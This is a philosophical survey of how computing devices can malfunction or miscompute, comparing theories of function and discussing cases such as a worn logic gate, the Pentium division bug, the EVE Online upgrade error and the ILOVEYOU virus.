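In 2007 Piccinini did not commit to a theory of function and left biologists and engineers to determine functions empirically. This is reasonable for explaining how computers work, but it is not enough to explain error, because whether the worn gate has gone wrong depends on which theory of function is correct.

On the causal-role theory, a part's function is whatever it contributes to something the whole system does. In the machine with the safety door, the worn gate's causal role is now to start the motor when either input is at 5 volts, and it does this perfectly. Coelho Mollo points out that a causal-role analysis of a faulty calculator can explain how its parts produce the incorrect outputs. The analysis does not identify those outputs as incorrect. An investigator chooses which capacity to explain, such as starting the motor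 or warming the cabinet, but this choice sets no standard of correctness unless she also decides what the machine ought to do.

On the selected-effects theory, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that explains why the type has persisted. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood explains why we have hearts. For artefacts, Coelho Mollo allows other kinds of selection, including trial and error and a designer's choice among alternative designs. If a manufacturer kept producing a gate because customers wanted it to compute AND, then computing AND is its function and the worn gate has malfunctioned. Wear cannot remove this function, because the function depends on why the gate was kept in production.

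Piccinini prefers the theory he developed with Justin Garson and Corey Maley, in which a function is a regular contribution to an organism's goals. An organism's basic goals are survival and inclusive fitness (roughly, its success in passing on its genes, partly through relatives). People also have other goals, and artefacts can have the function of contributing to them. Gates like the one in the example regularly help operators start the machine only when the door is shut, and they do this by computing AND. In the 2021 blog post *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini argues that the theory allows for malfunction, covers both organisms and artefacts, and doesn't require a history of selection, which neuroscientists usually can't discover.

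The worn gate no longer makes this contribution, so the theory has to refer to other gates of its type. If the type consists of gates from the same production line, the worn gate is an AND gate that has malfunctioned, but if it consists of gates that respond to voltages as this one does now, the worn gate is an OR gate that works correctly. The obvious reason to classify the gate by production line is that it was made there. The theory doesn't need a history of selection, but it seems to need at least this fact about the gate's origin.

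| Theory of function | Function of the worn gate | Is 5 volts for inputs of 5 and 0 a malfunction? | Facts from outside the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Whatever it now contributes to the machine, here OR | No | The rest of the machine and the capacity an investigator wants to explain |
| Selected effects | AND | Yes | Why people chose this design or kept producing it |
| Contribution to goals | AND, if its type is the production line | Yes, on the same condition | What people want from such gates, and where this one came from |

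A part that contributes to an organism's goals can give false alarms without malfunctioning. Suppose a bird uses 1 unit of energy when it flees and loses the equivalent of 100 when it ignores a real predator. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If one kind of rustle comes from a predator 5% of the time, a brain that triggers flight at every rustle of that kind is wrong about the predator 19 times out of 20, but it is still functioning as it should for the bird's survival. This supports Piccinini's distinction between miscomputation and misrepresentation.

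Piccinini also wanted to explain how much a part should do and when. His 2021 post considers a stomach that contains food but isn't digesting it, an example he credits to Elselijn Kingma. Hard exercise or poison can cause this. The stomach contributes equally little in both cases, but only the poisoned one has malfunctioned. *Teleological Functions* explains the difference by trade-offs. During exercise, the body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, which need it more urgently. Likewise, a phone may postpone a backup because its owner is on a video call or because its memory is failing, and something is wrong with the phone only in the second case. This helps explain delays and omissions, but it makes no difference to the worn gate, whose wrong output doesn't free any resources for a more urgent task.

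*Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) proposes a related theory, on which a part's function is a typical way in which items of its type contribute to what a containing system does. This reduces the need for history, but it has difficulty with errors that every item of a type makes. In his 2015 blog post, Piccinini gives the example of a bug in Intel's Pentium processor that led to a recall. A mistake in a chip's design is present in every copy, so finding this one required comparing the chip's answers with the arithmetic that Intel meant it to perform, rather than with the answers of a typical chip.

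### Whether anything has the function of computing

Coelho Mollo noticed a tension between medium independence and teleological function. Natural selection and contributions to goals both seem to depend on physical details. A neuron helps an animal survive because of its particular chemistry and connections, but a description of it as computing omits these details, so it is unclear how a neuron could have the function of computing.

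He rejects two ways of tying the function to physical quantities. If a computer's function is to transform some physical quantity or other by a rule, then thermostats and cell membranes compute too. If each computer's function is to transform one particular quantity, then an electronic adder is for processing voltages and a hydraulic adder is for processing water, so they cannot perform the same computation.

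Coelho Mollo's own solution for artefacts is that designers start with a blueprint of logic gates and memory and then look for materials that can carry it out. The blueprint specifies an AND gate before anyone chooses silicon. This explains why the gate should compute AND rather than just produce certain voltages, but it makes the designer's plan the source of the standard for correct computation.

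For brains, Coelho Mollo relies on functionalism, the view that Kripke and Putnam attacked. If other parts could replace an animal's neurons, preserve the pattern of causes and effects among them, and leave the animal just as likely to survive, then selection would depend on the pattern, which is medium-independent. Digestion is not medium-independent, because a replacement stomach would still have to act chemically on food. Coelho Mollo acknowledges that the argument depends on functionalism. If functionalism is false, a damaged brain circuit may still malfunction as living tissue, but we would need another reason to say that it miscomputes.

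### A prototype, a chance duplicate and a second-hand chip

Suppose an engineer builds the first gate of a new kind to compute AND, and in its first test it outputs 5 volts for inputs of 5 and 0 volts. Everybody in the laboratory would say that it doesn't work. But no earlier gate explains why this one exists, and no gate of its type has yet contributed to anyone's goals. A theory that bases function only on past performance therefore gives the prototype no function and can't count its output as a malfunction.

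Coelho Mollo's broader notion of selection avoids this result, because the engineer chose the design over others expecting it to compute AND. Piccinini could similarly appeal to the contribution the engineer meant the gate to make. Either way, her plan sets the standard for correct output before the device has done anything. Coelho Mollo argues that such functions are still objective, because there are facts about what designers and users intend.

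Fresco and colleagues imagine a plankton with two light sensors. It swims upward if both sensors receive bright light, drifts if both are in the dark, and otherwise moves sideways. If its ancestors survived because this behaviour took them to food near the surface, its visual system has the function of computing AND, and the plankton miscomputes if it swims upward in the dark. Philosophers also test theories of function on objects that come together by chance and so have no ancestors.

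Some of these plankton have evolved an additional part that uses the same visual system as an OR gate. In another plankton, an exact copy of this part appears by accident. The two animals are now physically identical, but Fresco and colleagues accept that the visual system has the function of computing OR only in the first. If both visual systems later failed in the same way to compute OR, the failure would be an error only in the first animal. The second animal's visual system could acquire the function in time, if computing OR kept contributing to the animal's fitness.

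On Piccinini's theory, a chance duplicate of an animal could have functions much sooner, because its heart would keep it alive from the first beat. A chance duplicate of the worn gate would have no function until somebody used it, because nobody would have made it to compute AND or relied on it to do so. Neither theory would count its outputs as errors. This seems right, even though the worn gate and its duplicate have the same threshold.

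A change of use is more common than either of these cases. Suppose a hobbyist takes the worn gate out of the machine and puts it in an alarm that should sound when either of two windows is open. The alarm needs OR, so the gate now serves the hobbyist's goals by computing OR. A selected-effects theorist can add that the hobbyist selected the gate for this job. The same 5-volt output is then an error by the manufacturer's standard and correct by the hobbyist's. These judgments are consistent because a worn-out AND gate can be a good part for an alarm.

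Fresco and colleagues imagine that half of the plankton move to another continent, where nothing in their bodies depends on the visual system's output any longer. They say the system still has the function of computing AND, but no longer computes. By the same reasoning, a gate can't miscompute once nothing uses its output, even if it responds to voltages exactly as before. An engineer testing a spare gate on a bench would probably disagree, though the conflict disappears if the engineer's meter counts as using the output.

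Goals can also conflict. A saboteur might replace the machine's AND gate with an OR gate so that the motor will start with the door open. The new gate serves the saboteur's goals and frustrates the owner's. On a theory based on contributions to goals, it has a function relative to each person's goals. To explain why the machine is now faulty, we have to add that the owner's or designer's purposes count for more than the saboteur's, and nothing in the circuit gives them that priority.

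### Functions relative to an observer

In 2018, Dewhurst proposed keeping Piccinini's mechanisms but dropping their teleological functions. Drawing on the work of the philosopher Carl Craver, he proposed that a mechanism has the function of computing only relative to an explanatory perspective, which depends on what somebody wants to explain. Coelho Mollo gives the example of a laptop, which we divide into transistors and memory to explain how it computes, but into heat sources and fans to explain how it stays cool. Both divisions fit the laptop's causal structure, and on this view neither captures what the laptop is really for.

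One of Dewhurst's reasons was that Piccinini's theory seemed circular. We can't tell what a part contributes to survival until we understand how it works, but on the mechanistic account we understand how it works by identifying its function. He allowed that a rough idea might be enough to start with for a heart, which visibly pumps, but he thought computing was much harder to recognise from the outside. This is a difficulty for neuroscientists, but a weaker objection to the existence of functions, because a part can contribute to an animal's survival before anyone knows how.

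Taking a perspective does not make just any description of a system correct. If 5 volts means 1, the worn gate's responses do not match AND, even for someone interested in AND. But Dewhurst accepts that almost every physical system computes something from some perspective. Whether the gate's output is a failure also depends on the perspective, because it is a failure only if somebody is interested in AND.

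Coelho Mollo distinguishes thin perspectives, which reflect one person's interests, from thick ones, which include a scientific community's theories, methods and standards of evidence. From thin perspectives, a system that correctly computes f also miscomputes g, h and any other function someone might prescribe. From a thick perspective, experiments and models might support the hypothesis that mechanisms in an animal's visual system have the function of extracting contours from shadows. If they do, an animal of that kind whose mechanisms compute something else has miscomputed, regardless of what an individual researcher would prefer.

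Coelho Mollo nevertheless argues that perspectives can't replace teleological functions. If a perspective reveals functions that exist anyway, Dewhurst's view is the same as Piccinini's. If it reveals only causes, the view is the same as Chalmers's, which has no place for miscomputation. The remaining option is that observers create the standard of error. Coelho Mollo thinks computing requires the possibility of error, so nothing would then compute independently of observers. He objects that computer and cognitive scientists distinguish systems that really compute from systems, such as the weather, that we only simulate on computers. He adds that if a brain computed only from an observer's perspective, its computing could not explain how anyone can observe.

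That last argument is a good reason not to make the brain's computations depend on observers. It doesn't apply to the gate, because nobody explains observation by appealing to gates in factory machines. Dewhurst could also reject the assumption that error is essential to computing. He could hold that what the gate computes is a fact, but that whether its output is wrong depends on somebody's interests. Coelho Mollo replies to views of this kind that they make computation little more than a label for causal structure. That may make the notion of computation less useful, but it doesn't show that the gate's output is wrong independently of everyone's interests.

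Coelho Mollo admits that the view he defends is vulnerable because it needs a theory that explains teleological functions in natural terms. He offers only provisional reasons to expect such a theory to succeed, chiefly that biologists use the notion of teleological function fruitfully.

The two sides would agree about most repairs but not about why a repair is needed. If the gate has a teleological function, its worn output is an error even if nobody notices it. From a thin perspective, the output is an error only for someone who wants the gate to compute AND. From a thick perspective, it is an error by engineers' shared standards, whatever any single user wants. Dewhurst can still call the gate a malfunctioning component relative to such interests, although he later denied that it miscomputes.

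### Where the standard comes from

Kripke's point that studying a machine by itself can't show which of its outputs are failures also applies to Piccinini's account. Suppose the factory also produces OR gates with a threshold of 2.5 volts. A new OR gate could match the worn AND gate in every present physical respect. If only the worn gate is malfunctioning, the difference must lie outside both gates, in their design, use or history. So on the mechanistic account, the standard of error for artefacts comes from outside the mechanism.

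Living things may be a partial exception. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue that the organisation of self-maintaining systems, typically organisms, is enough to ground norms. An animal's circuit helps keep the animal alive, and the animal in turn maintains the circuit. If the circuit stops contributing, we can call this a failure without consulting a designer or an observer. The standard lies outside the circuit but within the animal. The machine with the safety door has no comparable standard, because it does not maintain itself and whether the motor starts with the door open makes no difference to it.

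A device's function can be objective even if it depends on facts outside the device, and people can often check those facts in a data sheet or an order form. But this dependence weakens Piccinini's claim that the mechanistic account handles miscomputation better than its rivals. The output is wrong because of facts about design, use and history, which are not facts about the mechanism. Someone who holds a mapping account could add the same facts and have the same reason to call the gate's 5 volts an error.

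## Sorting design errors, software bugs and breakdowns, 2013 to 2025

If the standard for a device's output depends on its design, use and history, something can go wrong at many points before the device runs. Since 2013, philosophers have sorted computer errors by where they arise. They agree that a worn-out part is a fault in the machine, but disagree about bugs, because a machine with a bug does what its makers built or programmed it to do.

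### Five levels and five standards

In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) argue that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts use the word, is only one type of miscomputation. Their taxonomy divides the making of a computer system into five levels. A person is responsible for each of the first four, and the fifth is the running machine. The table applies the levels to a car park payment machine whose owner wants to charge £2 for each hour or part of an hour.

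| Level | Who is responsible | What happens there | Possible error in the payment machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | Architect | States what the system is for | The architect thinks the owner wants to charge by the day |
| Design specification | System designer | Sets detailed requirements | The requirements omit stays that last past midnight |
| Algorithm design | Algorithm designer | Chooses a procedure | The procedure rounds 90 minutes down to one hour |
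| Algorithm implementation | Engineer | Writes the program | The engineer leaves out a bracket |
| Algorithm execution | Nobody | The machine runs the program | A faulty memory cell turns £4 into £6 |

Buda and colleagues summarise the four kinds of error at these levels. A mistake is a conceptual error, such as misunderstanding what another person wanted, and can occur at any of the first four levels. A failure is a material error, such as a procedure that does not meet the requirements, and can occur at the second, third or fourth level. A slip is an error in the syntax or meaning of the program's text. Buda and colleagues find slips the least interesting because programming tools check for them before the program runs. An operational malfunction is a hardware breakdown while the program is running.

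At the level of design specification, a mistake makes the requirements inconsistent and a failure makes them incomplete. The car park's requirements would be inconsistent if they made the first hour free but also set a minimum charge of £2. At other levels, the distinction can depend on what somebody was thinking. The machine that rounds 90 minutes down charges £2 too little. That would be a mistake if the algorithm designer misunderstood "part of an hour", and a failure if the designer understood it but wrote the rounding carelessly. Nobody could tell which it was by examining the machine.

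Piccinini's 2007 list is mainly about the standard by which we judge a machine. As Dewhurst presents the list, a machine can miscompute relative to its designer's intentions, the designer's blueprint, or what the manufacturer built. It can also miscompute because it was programmed or used incorrectly. The same output can therefore be an error by some of Piccinini's standards and correct by others.

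### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave wrong answers when it divided. A well-known example is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The correct quotient is about 1.33382, but the chip returned about 1.33374. If we multiply the chip's unrounded answer by 3,145,727, we get 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

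The Pentium divided in small steps, as people do in long division. At each step it used the leading digits of the divisor and the remainder to look up the next digit of the quotient in a table. The digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0. Very few divisions reach those cells, and Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would go wrong. At 1,000 divisions a day, that is one error in about 25,000 years. Intel said that a script for copying the table into the chip's design had left out the five entries.

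At first Intel replaced the chip only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After much public criticism, it offered a replacement to anyone who asked, and it took a $475 million charge to cover the cost.

| Piccinini's standard | Is 1.33374 an error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intentions | Yes | Intel's engineers wanted the chip to divide correctly |
| Blueprint | Depends on the document | It is wrong by the table the engineers had worked out, but right by the final layout that went to the factory |
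| What the manufacturer built | No | Every part of the chip worked as the finished circuit required |
| Programming | No | A spreadsheet that told the chip to divide gave the right instruction |
| Use | No | The user typed the right numbers |

If Intel's explanation is correct, the bug counts as a failure of implementation under Fresco and Primiero's scheme. If an engineer had instead misunderstood which remainders could occur and worked out the table wrongly, it would have been a mistake in the design of the algorithm. Neither error would be an operational malfunction, even though the chip is hardware. But if a chip with a correct table had lost the relevant entry through wear, the same wrong quotient would have been the result of an operational malfunction.

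The distinction between design errors and breakdowns is therefore different from the one between software and hardware. A practical test is to swap the device for another of the same model. This fixes a breakdown but not a design error, which is why Intel had to supply replacements with a corrected table.

Whether a programmer had made an error could also change without any change in the chip. Programmers soon wrote a workaround that recognised the risky divisors and multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which avoids the faulty cells and leaves the quotient the same. After that, writing software for the flawed Pentiums without the workaround was arguably a programming error, although it had not been one a few months earlier.

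### Dewhurst's objection to counting bugs

Fresco and Primiero counted both design errors and errors of functioning as miscomputations. Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, replied that a mistake by someone outside a mechanism, such as a programmer, cannot make it miscompute if it is in good physical order. In his view, anyone who accepts the mechanistic account should not count design errors as miscomputations.

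Dewhurst argued again in 2020 that we should judge a computing mechanism by the design it actually has, whatever its designer hoped for, because the mechanism understands neither the rules it receives nor what its digits mean. He quotes Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century inventor of calculating machines, who complained that people had twice asked him whether a machine given the wrong figures would produce the right answers.

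By this reasoning, only a departure from what the manufacturer built is an operational malfunction, and Piccinini's other four kinds of miscomputation are design errors. The payment machine that rounds down carries out a bad procedure correctly, and the Pentium used a bad table correctly.

Dewhurst is right that the mistake began with a person in these cases, but that doesn't settle whether the result is wrong. If a cook faithfully follows a misprinted recipe, the soup can be too salty even though the cook made no mistake. Much of the disagreement is about whether "miscomputation" refers to the process or its result. The Pentium followed its table at every step but gave wrong answers to divisions it was supposed to perform, so it miscomputed only in the second sense.

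Manufacturing errors are harder for Dewhurst's position. In 2020 he treated them as design errors too, with the manufacturer as a kind of designer. If dust ruins one entry in a chip's table at the factory, the finished chip computes correctly relative to its own structure, so it does not miscompute. If the same entry in a second chip fails the day after the sale, that chip returns the same wrong quotients, but Dewhurst's 2014 position would count them as miscomputations. He later avoided this odd result by denying that the second chip miscomputes.

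### Whether copies of a program can malfunction

In *On malfunctioning software* (2015), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue that copies of a program cannot malfunction at all. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It misfunctions if it can do its job but also has an unwanted side effect that normal items of its type don't have, like a car that squeals because a belt is slipping.

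Both definitions compare an item with others of its type, and the argument about software depends on this comparison:

1. A copy of a program malfunctions only if it does worse than normal copies of the same program.
2. All the copies contain the same instructions.
3. If one copy does worse than the others, the cause must therefore lie outside it, usually in the hardware.
4. If all the copies do equally badly, the fault is in the design they share.

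Floridi and colleagues give the example of a program that should multiply x by y, but that somebody has written to add them. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12. They say that, strictly, we should judge a copy of this program by whether it adds, and by that standard it works. The programmer has still made an error, because the program does not meet its specification. We therefore judge a copy against the code, and the code against the specification.

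They use this result against Ruth Millikan's view that members of any functional category can be defective. They argue that software has functions but that its copies cannot dysfunction.

The fourth step applies to much more than software. Every Pentium with the flawed table returned the same wrong quotient, so none was worse at that division than others of its type. Floridi and colleagues accept a similar conclusion about badly designed ballpoint pens, which write badly but as well as one can expect of pens of that design. If software is special, it must be because its copies have no parts of their own that wear out.

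But copies can be damaged. Floridi and colleagues mention a CD-ROM on which a scratch has corrupted an instruction, and they consider it debatable whether the software itself malfunctions. We could say that the disc contains a defective copy of the program, in which case a copy can malfunction. Or we could say that it no longer contains a copy, but this preserves their conclusion only by not counting anything defective as a copy. We don't normally treat hardware this way, since we still count a worn AND gate as one of the AND gates from its production line.

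The third step faces a different problem, which another of their examples illustrates. A short program in the language C calculates factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. It returns the result as a "long", a type of whole number whose size depends on the system. On Windows a long normally has 32 binary digits, and on 64-bit versions of Apple's macOS it has 64. The correct value of 13! is 6,227,020,800, which is too large for 32 binary digits. The Windows version typically drops the highest binary digit, as the eight-bit adder did, and returns 1,932,053,504. The Mac version returns the correct value.

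Both versions can run on the same processor, and no hardware has failed. Floridi and colleagues count packages of one program for different machines as copies of it, so here one copy is less reliable than another. They could reply that each compiled version is a separate type, since they also identify a software type with the compiled program. Or they could fairly blame the programmer for using a long, but that would not explain why the two versions differ at 13!, because the Mac version contains the same design error and goes wrong only from 21! onwards.

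They do allow that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense. Suppose that every copy of one word processor restarts when a user types in English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a rival program handles the same steps without trouble. We can then say the first program misfunctions compared with the second.

A referee asked what we should say if only one word processor existed. Floridi and colleagues answer that we could compare it with a possible program that meets the same requirements but does not restart. This makes the comparison redundant, because we could say directly that the requirements should rule out the restart. They themselves conclude that such cases always reduce to errors in the design or specification.

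### The limits of an engineer's control

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object that this argument rests on two assumptions. One is that software is a self-contained unit, and the other is that engineers use it to control a machine's behaviour completely. Neither is true of current practice, they argue. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and organisations contribute to creating and running it. A program's performance can therefore vary without any hardware failure or design error.

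Both sides discuss a bug in the multiplayer game *EVE Online*. Thorsteinsson (2007), who directed the game's software group, explains what happened in *About the boot.ini issue*. The game had a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file that Windows used to start the computer. On 5 December 2007 the company released an upgrade with a script that was supposed to delete the game's file and install a new one. The script first selected the game's folder, and the engineers assumed that the delete command would apply there, as the copy command did. But the delete command used the top folder of the drive unless the script specified another one, so it deleted the Windows file.

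Floridi and colleagues write that several thousand computers failed to start. Thorsteinsson reported that fewer than 215 affected users had contacted the company. Windows could recover by itself if it was on the first partition of the startup drive. Most of the company's own computers seem to have been set up this way, which helps explain why its tests missed the problem.

Identical copies of the upgrade thus disabled some computers but not others, although no hardware had broken. Floridi and colleagues could answer that every copy did the same thing, since each deleted the file, and that only the surroundings differed. The copies would then still be equally good, but an engineer who knew everything about the copy might not know whether the customer's computer would start.

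The case supports the objection to complete control better than the claim that software can fail without a design error. The script left out a folder name, and Thorsteinsson accepted that this was his company's mistake. He wondered why Windows did not protect the file but declined to blame Microsoft. Buda and colleagues complain that de Haas and Houkes's reading of the case simply moves some of the blame to Windows engineers.

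Suppose one program deletes temporary files after a week, as its specification requires, and another keeps unfinished letters as temporary files for up to a month, as its specification permits. Somebody who installs both will lose letters, although both programs meet their specifications and the hardware works. We could call this a design error in one of the programs only by adding a requirement that neither specification contained.

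In a short summary of *Can't software malfunction?*, de Haas (2025) writes that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it. That fits the lost letters, but it fits *EVE Online* less well, because a missing folder name explains most of what went wrong.

### Spreadsheet art and the ILOVEYOU virus

If several people's decisions affect what a program does, perhaps several people help set the standard for it. Buda and colleagues defend this view with two examples from 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi, who had just retired and did not want to pay for graphics software, began making pictures with the drawing tools in Microsoft's spreadsheet program Excel. Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, wrote a virus disguised as a love letter attached to an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU". It stole passwords, replaced files and sent itself to everyone in the victim's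 address book.

No specification covered either use. On the layered account, both are therefore incorrect uses with side effects. Buda and colleagues object that this ignores the obvious difference between them. They propose treating the specification as a collection of demands from everyone involved, including designers, programmers, policymakers and end users.

On their account, an unusual use can pass through several stages. One person tries it, others copy it, experts develop tools for it, and finally the makers either include it in the specification or forbid it. Microsoft's developers promoted spreadsheet art and improved Excel's drawing tools, but they responded to the virus by blocking macros (small programs inside documents) from the internet by default.

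Buda and colleagues define a pragmatic miscomputation as a case in which a device allows an unusual use that its specification explicitly forbids. A use that nobody foresaw is therefore not automatically an error, which is a sensible way to treat Horiuchi's pictures. The result is more awkward for the ILOVEYOU virus. By their own account, the specification did not at first exclude what de Guzman did, so under this definition the computers that ran the virus in 2000 were no more miscomputing than Horiuchi's was.

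After the makers introduced the ban, a computer that let such a macro through would be miscomputing. But it would also be violating its specification, which the older account already counts as an error. The new theory is more useful for explaining how specifications change. It explains why a program's makers may accept a use they never intended, and why they sometimes realize they should have forbidden something only after somebody has done it.

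### What makes a specification binding

A specification can show that an output is wrong only if it sets a definite requirement for that case. The factorial program is required to obtain the factorial of an integer, but the integers include −1, which has no factorial. Given −1, the program would call itself with −2, then −3 and so on, moving further from 0, where it should stop. The specification leaves open whether the program should report an error, so we can criticise the specification but cannot use it to decide which output would have been correct.

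However, no specification can cover everything. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a camera that takes good pictures but burns its owner. A list of every harm a camera should avoid would never be complete, so they treat safety as a constraint on how the camera performs its function rather than as part of the function. Similarly, the victims of ILOVEYOU had a legitimate complaint about what happened to their computers even if nobody had written "do not send the owner's passwords to a stranger" in a specification.

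A specification must also be independent of the output it is used to judge. If Intel could have made 1.33374 correct by describing the flawed table in a manual, any chipmaker could eliminate a design error by documenting it. In its technical documents, Intel avoids this problem by listing errata, which are defects that can make a chip depart from its published specification, separately from changes to the specification. A documented defect is still a defect, although a programmer who knows about it can avoid it.

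Makers can normally change the specification for later versions of their products, but this does not change what they promised to people who bought earlier ones. Users can set their own standards for things they own. Horiuchi needed nobody's permission to paint in Excel, and if its fill tool had produced the wrong colour, the output would have been wrong for his purpose even if no accountant ever noticed. De Guzman's virus also did what he wanted, but it ran on other people's computers. The difference between the two uses therefore depends partly on who had the right to decide what each computer was for, which cannot be determined from a list of everyone's demands.

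An engineer can apply these standards without a general theory of what computing is. She needs to know which version of the specification applies and who had the authority to approve it. In the Pentium case, Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. When it later offered new chips to everyone, customers no longer had to show that need, because Intel had sold all of them a chip that was supposed to divide correctly.

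## Whether a broken computer miscomputes or computes something else, 2018 to 2026

An engineer with the right specification can say that the worn gate's output is wrong, but it is harder to say whether the gate has computed AND badly or computed OR well. Tucker argues that the gate computes OR when it should compute AND, and that this is miscomputation. Dewhurst agrees that it computes OR but denies that it miscomputes. Fresco and Shagrir argue that failures like the worn gate's are a problem for any account that makes a norm part of what computing is.

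### Actual and proper functions

According to Tucker, a theory of miscomputation has to explain what a system computes, what it should compute, and how the two can differ. He thinks the third part may be trivial once the first two are explained.

He determines what a system computes solely from its internal dispositions, meaning what its parts would do in response to each possible input. On this view, which philosophers call individualism, the gate's designer, history and neighbours make no difference to which function it computes. He accepts any of the standard theories of what a system should compute, whether they appeal to design, natural selection or the system's role in a larger one, because all of them rely on facts outside the system. What the gate computes can therefore differ from what it should compute, as when wear lowers its threshold but doesn't change what its maker wanted.

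The worn gate ought to compute AND but is now disposed to compute OR. Tucker calls AND its proper function and OR its actual function.

Tucker adds that we must be able to state the norm in terms of the system's own behaviour. "When the input is above 5 volts, output more than 5 volts" is a norm of this kind. "Output whatever voltage lets the larger machine work as an AND gate" is not, because the required voltage depends on the rest of the machine. Outside facts explain why the norm applies, but they aren't part of it. Data sheets likewise list voltages without mentioning the customers who need them.

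This account covers design errors as well as damage. If an engineer wants a device that distinguishes three voltage ranges but builds one that distinguishes only two, the device miscomputes even when it is undamaged.

### What counts as a digit in a broken device

Tucker developed his account partly as a criticism of Piccinini's. When both inputs are 0, his three devices should all output the digit 0, which here is any positive voltage up to 5. One works, a damaged one outputs 9 volts, and one outputs nothing. All three have the same teleological function. If that function alone determined what they compute, they would all be computing the same thing, including the one with no output. In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, an earlier draft that appeared online with comments, Tucker tentatively attributed this view to Piccinini, who replied that it was absurd and not his.

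Piccinini proposed that we group a broken device's voltages into digits as we would in a working one, and then check its input and output digits. If anything above 5 volts counts as 1 in a working device, the damaged device's 9-volt output for the inputs 0 and 0 is a 1, so the device has miscomputed. Tucker doubted that this proposal was implicit in Piccinini's 2015 book, where Piccinini states that a mechanism's physical states do not belong to any digit while it is not performing its function. By that rule, the 9-volt output would not be a digit, and the damaged device would not be computing.

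The new proposal has trouble with a jammed device. Suppose that up to 3 volts counts as 0 and more than 5 volts as 1, and that the device always outputs 2 volts. Given 2 and 7 volts, it seems to compute 0 from the inputs 0 and 1. But the inputs had no influence on the output, so Tucker concludes that the device isn't computing. Piccinini could avoid this problem by adding that a broken device computes only if its outputs still depend on its inputs in a regular way.

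Tucker gives another example against this improved version. A working device counts voltages as before and should give 0 when both inputs are 1. A damaged device of the same kind responds alike to all voltages up to 6, and differently only above 8. Given 6 and 6 volts, both devices put out 3 volts. If we group the voltages as the working device does, both have correctly given 0 for the inputs 1 and 1. Tucker objects that the damaged device doesn't distinguish 6 volts from 3, so it is wrong to describe them as different digits for that device. On his description, it has given 0 for the inputs 0 and 0. He counts this as a miscomputation, even though the output voltage is right, because the device groups voltages in a way it shouldn't.

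Both descriptions are useful. Tucker's helps us predict what the damaged device will do with other inputs. Piccinini's explains why nothing went wrong later in the machine, since the next part received the 0 it needed.

Piccinini also asked how a device considered alone could determine which of its many physical states count as the same digit. Tucker answered that his theory is as well worked out as Piccinini's, because it is the same theory without the teleology. This answer is convincing for inputs, since a gate's responses show which input voltages it distinguishes, but less so for outputs, because a gate doesn't respond to its own output. Suppose wear makes an AND gate put out 3 volts where it should put out 5. The gate still has two different outputs and, considered alone, still computes AND. But if the next gate responds to anything below 4 volts as a 0, it will never receive a 1 from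 the worn gate.

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski made a related objection in his comments on the draft, arguing that what a gate computes may depend on the gates around it. Tucker replied that looking at the surroundings may only be how we find out what a gate computes. We recognize people by their faces, but that doesn't tell us what makes someone the same person over time. In the 3-volt example, however, the next gate is more than evidence of what the first gate computes, because lowering the next gate's threshold from 4 volts to 2 would let the 1 through without changing the first gate. This is a good reason to group a gate's outputs by their effects on other parts, as Piccinini does.

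### Solar systems that compute

If internal dispositions are enough for computing, some things that nobody built or uses will compute. Tucker accepts that his account may imply that solar systems compute. Piccinini avoids this result by requiring a teleological function, which solar systems lack. Tucker considers this a small advantage, because on Piccinini's account a solar system would compute if an intelligent alien used it to compute, without any change in the planets. He thinks it is a worse mistake to say that the jammed device computes, because its internal structure makes computing impossible in any surroundings.

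This result does very little harm to Tucker's account of error, because there is nothing the planets should compute, so they can't miscompute. But it weakens his claim that the worn gate is still computing. If even the planets compute, this claim means little more than that the gate responds to its inputs in a regular way.

Tucker offers a variant, quasi-individualism, for readers who dislike the result. On this view, a system computes only if computing is one of its teleological functions, but its internal dispositions alone determine which function it computes. Solar systems therefore do not compute, while the worn gate still computes OR. Tucker prefers the simpler view.

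### Dewhurst's case against miscomputation

Some philosophers had already doubted that computing systems make errors of their own. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) argues that it is hard to see how a system can miscompute except from an observer's point of view. It accepts only a weak form of miscomputation, in which a computation does not go as the observer expects. But expectation is a poor standard of error, because a technician who knows that the gate is worn will expect 5 volts for inputs of 5 and 0 and still order a replacement.

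Dewhurst divides supposed miscomputations into design errors and operational malfunctions, and argues, without relying on expectations, that neither kind qualifies. He attributed design errors to people in 2014 and added an argument about malfunctions in 2020. Like Tucker, he holds that a device that has stopped computing can't miscompute. If a damaged component still computes, the damage has changed its physical structure and therefore the rule it follows. On his view, a component follows a rule just by responding to inputs as its structure makes it respond. The worn gate's structure once embodied AND but now embodies OR, so the gate computes OR correctly.

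He treats computer viruses similarly. An infected machine either keeps computing or stops, and whether the virus causes a malfunction depends on whose purposes we judge by, the owner's or the virus author's.

Dewhurst accepts that the worn gate is a malfunctioning component, but he thinks it would be misleading, though fairly harmless, to say that it miscomputes. He argues that the gate has no access to the rule its designer intended and can't be blamed for following another. The same argument would show that the gate isn't malfunctioning, because it has no access to the standard for that either. If the designer's intention can make the gate defective, it can also make the gate's output an error. Blame is irrelevant, since a slow clock shows the wrong time even though we don't blame it.

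He makes an exception for semantic accounts. If computing requires representation, a malfunction that makes a device misrepresent its surroundings might count as a miscomputation. He mentions this to be fair, since he doesn't think such accounts work.

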